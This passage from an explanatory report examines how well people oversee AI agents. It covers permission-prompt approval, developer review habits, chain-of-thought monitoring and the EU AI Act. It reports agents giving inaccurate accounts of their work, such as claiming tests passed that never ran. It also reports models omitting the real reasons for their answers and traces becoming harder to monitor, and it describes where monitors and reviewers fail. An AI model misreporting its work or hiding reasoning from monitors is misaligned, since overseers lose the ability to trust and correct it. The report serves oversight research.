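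The researchers expected a visible failure to make people more careful. When a silent flaw came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. If the difference is real, a single success was enough to make people less careful again, whereas the Berlin students who received an early wrong diagnosis kept checking for the rest of the session. But only six people had the task in between, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

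A broader comparison found no effect. Participants fixed 38.9% of the silent flaws that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. The result is hard to interpret because everyone did the two rounds in the same order, so even participants who met the silent flaw first in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first round.

### Did people know they had missed something?

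For 34 of the 43 flaws that remained in the code, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked. In the second round, people fixed 18 of 35 silent flaws, up from 10 of 36, yet their average confidence hardly changed. They made extra checks about as often as before (in roughly 91% of tasks), but more of those checks concerned the task's requirements. They may have learned from the results or just from practice.

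People were somewhat better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. Their ratings of their own thoroughness averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the flaw and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the 16 people who fixed one flaw and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task where they fixed it, and one rated themselves less thorough. However, they gave these ratings after each task, and someone who has just found a flaw has good reason to think they checked thoroughly.

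Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent flaws. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no reliable difference. Companies may therefore gain more by choosing overseers who could do the work themselves than by choosing experienced agent users. Participants fixed 8% of the hardest flaws and 75% of the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to how often programmers would catch flaws in real code.

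### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but it also acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too.

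The approval rate depends on how many requests are dangerous and on how often people reject each kind:

approval rate = 1 − (dangerous share × dangerous requests rejected) − (harmless share × harmless requests rejected)

An approval rate can't show how carefully people read requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only that one has an approval rate of 99.9%, just below the 100% of a reviewer who approves everything without looking. At a rate of 97%, users would reject 30 requests in every 1,000, and at least 29 of those would be harmless. They might reject a harmless command because they want the agent to try something else.

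It also leaves out requests that people have turned off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by showing a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The command appeared in a permission request partway through each session, and approving it did not run anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

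This is much better evidence than the approval rate, but Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users apparently do, they could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent early in a session but hardly at all by the end. The decline could mean that repeated requests wear people down. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working in an environment made for the study, where a mistake would not have damaged their own projects.

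Anthropic published these figures while replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so evidence of poor human review supported its case for the change. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People may engage more with plans because they are about the user's goal, appear less often than commands and are easier to read. But users can also reject a plan to ask for a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they had found errors.

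### What developers say they read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about the agents they use. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. When asked about their attention in general, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, so some evidently felt attentive without reading carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time.

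About three-quarters of the developers said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra system privileges. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The groups and situations differed, but the contrast is a reason not to accept developers' accounts of their own care without other evidence.

Several interviewees gave practical reasons for not reading. One said clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another, with three hours to deliver something, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result and ship it. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

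Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise agents before, during and after a run. The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Most put their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, gave the agent small tasks, and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. Agents given longer tasks might also need more watching.

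The developers often reviewed something other than the code. Some looked at the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some skimmed the change summary or the names of new functions. Others relied on the tests, and one said that reviewing test results was easier than going through the code.

Using tests this way can save a lot of work, but several developers recognised that it depends on the quality of the tests. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent flaw passed the tests. The risk of missing such flaws is probably greater when the agent also writes the tests, since a misunderstood requirement could affect both the code and the test meant to catch the mistake.

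One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. But reading every line only helps someone who can judge the code. Another developer said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit" about a feature they had released in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

### When the process looks reasonable

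In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. Ten of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

Others saw a problem and let it pass. One noticed that the agent was not on the official website, then said "I'm just gonna trust it." Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. A choice like this is easy to miss because the agent never presents it as a decision. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find important choices an agent did not raise with its user and can point to the evidence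 for them.

In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers with three different summaries of the agent's work. They could also open the full list of steps. They rejected 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so some of the difference could be due to how hard the questions were.

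When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process had seemed reasonable or logical. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a misread price, and a flowchart shows the steps more clearly than the price. But people also struggled when a summary left out the process, and they went back to the full list of steps more often when they had the checklist.

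The third study tested an improved checklist, linked to the steps and screenshots behind each item. Another 12 people judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary list of steps. They were right 77% of the time with the checklist and 73% without it. The averages in the paper imply that this small gain came entirely from accepting more of the right answers:

| | Ordinary steps | Linked checklist |
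|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The checklist helped people find errors faster but not more often, and it made them more confident when they missed one. One likely reason is that it repeated the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick for that requirement. There were only 11 wrong acceptances for each interface, so the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which they said they would not do in everyday life.

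### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People can also watch an agent live and stop it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 16 mock websites, each built to steer visitors into a choice they might not want. One had a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants used eight of the sites alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, using the other eight. They could let the recording run, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed.

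Tang and colleagues write that watching the agent helped people avoid the manipulation on 14 of the 16 sites, but their figures show an improvement on ten, no change on four and a worse result on two. With the ticked box, 80% of people avoided the manipulation when watching the agent, compared with 33% when working alone.

This result was partly due to Operator, which avoided most of the manipulations without help and stopped to ask for confirmation at the ticked box. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to, but otherwise they tended to accept its choices. They also often skipped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, which protected them from the manipulation even if they had not noticed it.

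Participants seem to have noticed slightly less manipulation when they watched the agent, reporting none in 66% of cases compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several said they had attended only to the item the agent selected, and one had not noticed the alternatives. Some followed the agent's written plan and paid no attention to its actions on the page. This narrowed attention resembles the narrowed search in the chocolate inspection experiment, but the evidence for it comes from what participants remembered, because the study did not track their eyes.

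### Does the summary match the work?

Many developers read the agent's final message and little else, so it matters how well that message describes what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final reports in a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The action log is a useful standard for comparison because the software records it automatically and the agent doesn't write it.

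The average report referred to only 9% of the agent's actions, but this figure understates how much the reports covered. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. If a report correctly said "I updated all the price pages" after 20 edits, only one of those edits would count. Some omissions are also reasonable, since most readers don't want to hear about every file the agent opened.

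The reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to correct the code, with a difference of only 1.6 percentage points. A reader therefore can't tell from a report's completeness whether something went wrong.

Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. The researchers found this case by hand. Their automated method for judging such claims agreed poorly with human judgement, so the study can't show how common such claims are. Even one case matters for developers who use test results instead of reading the code, because they need to see the results themselves, not just the agent's statement about them.

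Agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. This was not a fault in itself, since developers were no more likely to change the code later when an agent had departed from its plan. The researchers wanted to know whether the final report then described the plan or the work. They sorted everything into broad types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands, and calculated:

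drift = share of the report's steps that match the plan − share that match the log

Steps counted as matches only if they appeared in the same order. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skip the tests and still report all three steps. Every reported step then matches the plan and two-thirds match the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

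The median score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the more the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation held after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. The categories are too broad to show that any particular report was false, and the study covers only sessions in which the agent stated a plan.

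The pattern is still a problem for anyone who reviews an agent by comparing its summary with the plan they approved. The summary may match the plan even though the agent did something else, and the reviewer would find the difference only in the log or the finished work.

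## What this means for oversight that depends on people reading model reasoning

From December 2027, European law will require companies to design certain AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The law depends on people catching errors themselves. AI companies already monitor their own models' reasoning traces, but other models do most of the reading and pick out cases for people, so this monitoring depends on how people handle those cases.

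### The duty in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*, official online text as amended in July 2026). The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

The Article mentions interpretation tools, which could include AI rationales, as one thing that may help. But it doesn't require anyone to read a reasoning trace or look at every output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its most specific rule is that two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't apply in police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate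 under EU or national law.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) starts it on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before their start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

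*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty about awareness of this bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. Awareness may also do little by itself. Everyone in the Berlin experiments had heard that the aid could fail and that they should check each diagnosis, but many still followed a wrong one.

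### Who reads reasoning traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the best-known proposal for using reasoning traces in oversight, did not assume that people would read most of them. It defines a monitor as "an automated system" that reads a model's chain of thought (its reasoning trace) and flags suspicious cases, which the developer can then block or review in more depth.

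Korbak and colleagues point out that most current language models can do only a limited number of calculation steps before producing the next piece of text. To reason for longer, a model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, so some of its reasoning must appear in the trace. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to. But Korbak and colleagues warn that the incriminating part may still be missing, and that some harmful actions may take little reasoning.

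They make no recommendation on whether companies should show traces to users. Users who saw the traces could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train the traces to look safe, which would make them less informative.

OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors full records of the model's work inside the company, including reasoning traces. It has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use in which the model operates tools. The overview mentions a "significant compute cost", which implies that software does the reading. OpenAI argued in an earlier post that monitoring agents by hand "almost certainly won't scale".

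Outside investigators have the same problem. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 records of OpenAI's agents at work, with full reasoning traces. At the earlier estimate of 20 minutes per 100 steps, reading that many records would take more than 430 hours if each had only 100 steps, and METR describes the records as extremely long. The investigators "heavily" delegated the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

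People still read excerpts. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions an OpenAI report that printed such passages beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a score for how easily a person can follow a model's traces, but a model would assign the score, after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings.

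### The chance of catching an error

A person who is meant to catch an error by reading a trace has to get through several stages, and a simple model multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

chance of catching an error = chance of opening × chance of reading × chance of noticing × chance of acting

Each chance applies only to people who got through the stage before. The chance of noticing, for instance, is the share of readers who notice the error. Suppose that 45% of reviewers open the trace, half of those read it, 90% of the readers notice the error, and 80% of those who notice it reject the output. All four figures are assumed:

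0.45 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.16

The reviewers would catch about one error in six, even though nearly everyone who reads the trace notices the error. The next table shows what happens if one stage improves. The right-hand column assumes a long trace in which readers notice only 30% of errors.

| Change | Short trace (90% of readers notice) | Long trace (30% of readers notice) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.05 |
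| Every reader notices the error | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Everyone opens the trace | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Everyone opens it, but those who would have skipped it read it only 20% of the time | 0.24 | 0.08 |

With the short trace, making the error obvious would barely help, because few people read far enough to reach it. Making everyone open the trace would more than double the catch rate if the people who now skip it read as much as those who open it. They probably wouldn't, since they are likely to be less interested in it. With the long trace, helping readers notice the error would do more than making everyone open the trace. A company therefore needs to know where its own reviewers drop out before it redesigns anything.

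The model leaves out errors that people catch in other ways. For example, the intensive care doctors seem to have rejected extreme doses because they remembered their own prescriptions.

Adding reviewers helps if they work independently and any one of them can stop the output:

chance that at least one of three catches it = 1 − (1 − 0.16)^3 ≈ 0.41

But reviewers tend to have the same habits. Suppose half of all errors are in cases that look so routine nobody opens the trace. To keep the same average, each reviewer must catch about 32% of the other errors. Three reviewers would then catch 35% of all errors instead of 41%, and if all three caught and missed the same ones, they would do no better than one. Using three reviewers would also stop more good outputs. If each independently rejected 3% of these, together they would reject almost 9%. The two-person rule for biometric matches involves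 the same trade-off.

### When the trace leaves out the reason

Even a perfect reader can't notice something that isn't in the trace. If we also assume that only 70% of errors leave a visible sign there, the chance of catching an error falls from 0.16 to 0.11. Perfect attention at every stage would raise that chance to 0.70 at most.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways monitoring a model's reasoning trace can fail: the trace omits the relevant information, states it unclearly, or states it clearly but the reader draws the wrong conclusion. More careful reading mainly helps with the third. The paper reports that training can make traces more informative, but leaves open how well the gains survive further training.

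An experiment with edited reasoning traces shows that a model's later explanation can leave out something that plainly influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had an item, such as Einstein, that each model named more than 99% of the time, averaged across the questions. The researchers then edited the model's trace to include a reason for omitting that item. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others sounded plausible. They collected 45,000 answers and asked the models why they had not mentioned the item.

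| Model | Still named the item, extreme → plausible reason | Disclosed the inserted reason, extreme → plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% → 43.6% | 5.1% → 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% → 7.1% | 17.9% → 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% → 13.9% | 1.0% → 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but on average the models did not mention an extreme reason more than 90% of the time. They gave other explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers appear to have asked the follow-up question even when the model had named the item after all. Leaving out those cases could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to only about 7% for extreme reasons, but to as much as 63% for plausible ones.

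The trace contained the real reason, so people would have found it by reading the trace, but usually not by asking the model to explain itself. This supports reading the trace, but many users see only a summary.

A trace can also contain faulty reasoning when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school maths problems for which a program could check every step. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always had valid traces. The hardest problems took 23 operations, while the models had trained on problems with at most 15. On these hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid traces.

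More than half of these invalid traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic. In one example, a step should add the number of salivary glands to another quantity. A trace that added the number of manatees instead would get the same result, because both numbers are 21, and a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error.

The researchers also trained models on traces with a tenth of the words in most sentences scrambled. None of the traces these models produced passed the checks, but the models got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, compared with 58.0% for those trained on clean traces. A trace can therefore help a model reach the answer without being a valid argument for it. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues stress that they did not measure faithfulness. A model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its trace is invalid.

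Recent disclosures suggest that reasoning traces are becoming less useful for oversight. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also finds its newest model harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its traces remain legible. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection, so they don't show how often the model omits such information in ordinary use.

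### Keep people reading, but make the checks cheap

One response is to keep people in charge of checking and make checking easier. People have information that the system lacks, such as why a loan applicant was out of work. Better displays can help them notice errors, as the interactive graph did for students checking maths solutions. A company that records how many reviewers open, read and act on a trace can also find the weakest stage and improve it.

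This approach is least convincing for the outputs that most need oversight, such as long pieces of code, because no display makes them as easy to check as a route through a maze. A display can also speed up checking and make people more confident without helping them catch more errors, as the linked checklist for web agents seems to have done.

### Let models read first

Models can read every trace and send people only the suspicious ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 traces contain a serious error, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. People then receive about 109 traces instead of 10,000. If they open and read all of them, and notice and act as often as in the short-trace example, they catch:

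0.9 (flagged) × 0.9 (noticed) × 0.8 (acted on) ≈ 0.65

That is four times the original 0.16, with about 1% of the reading. But about 100 of the 109 flagged traces would be false alarms, and reviewers might start dismissing flagged traces after a glance, as the breast radiologists did with their tool's marks.

Errors the monitor misses are a more serious problem, because nobody would look at them. When the AI failed to mark a cancer in the mammography experiment, readers found it far less often than they did without AI. A monitor may also make the same mistake as the model it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a case in which a jury, apparently of AI models, unanimously accepted an analysis that human reviewers rejected as technically incorrect.

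Spot checks of unflagged traces would rarely reveal such misses. In the example, one serious error remains among 9,891 unflagged traces, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which supports trace monitoring, concludes that significant technical advances are needed before a robust argument for a system's safety can rest on it.

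### Count human review only if someone has tested it

A stricter position is that a company should not list human review as a safeguard until it knows how many errors its reviewers catch. The test in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command shows how little an approval step can guarantee. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand an agent, can see what it does and can control it. Otherwise they risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

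Testing overseers once may not be enough. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that overseers lose their skill when AI does the work they used to practise on. It proposes that rules require a "demonstrated ability to override the system" instead of just requiring a reviewer to be present. It also suggests regular practice without AI, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot.

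This position could lead companies to drop untested reviewers instead of testing them. Reviewers who catch 16 of every 100 serious errors are a poor safeguard, but without them all 100 would get through. Human review also has purposes that a detection rate doesn't measure, such as giving a rejected loan applicant someone to appeal to. A company could keep its reviewers for these reasons and, until a test shows otherwise, estimate its risk as if they catch nothing.

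Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the share of harmful behavior that their monitoring systems miss, and to say how the tested set-up differs from the one in use. A company could report the same two things about its human reviewers.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A company can get such a figure by planting outputs with known errors among reviewers' ordinary cases. The reviewers know that tests happen but not when. The software records whether they open the trace, how long it stays open and what they decide. It also prevents a planted output from taking effect if someone approves it. The company also needs to track how often the same reviewers reject good outputs, since a person who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

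Some of the planted errors should be visible in the trace and others only in the evidence, because a reviewer who reads traces closely but never opens a source would catch most of the first kind and few of the second. Difficulty also matters, because programmers in the coding experiment fixed most of the easiest silent flaws but few of the hardest. A company could therefore get almost any result it wanted by choosing easier or harder errors.

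A few planted cases are not enough to measure precisely how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 3 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is roughly 5% to 36%, and catching 16 of 100 narrows it to about 10% to 24%. Small teams would need months to plant 100 cases without showing reviewers too many fakes.

Frequent fakes may also make the measured rate higher than it would be in ordinary work, because a reviewer who meets an error in every twentieth case will probably read more suspiciously than one who meets a real error once a year. The extra suspicion could be useful, as the Berlin students who experienced an early wrong diagnosis kept checking for the rest of the session. But it would last only as long as the company kept planting errors, and the measured rate would apply only to the kinds of error it planted.
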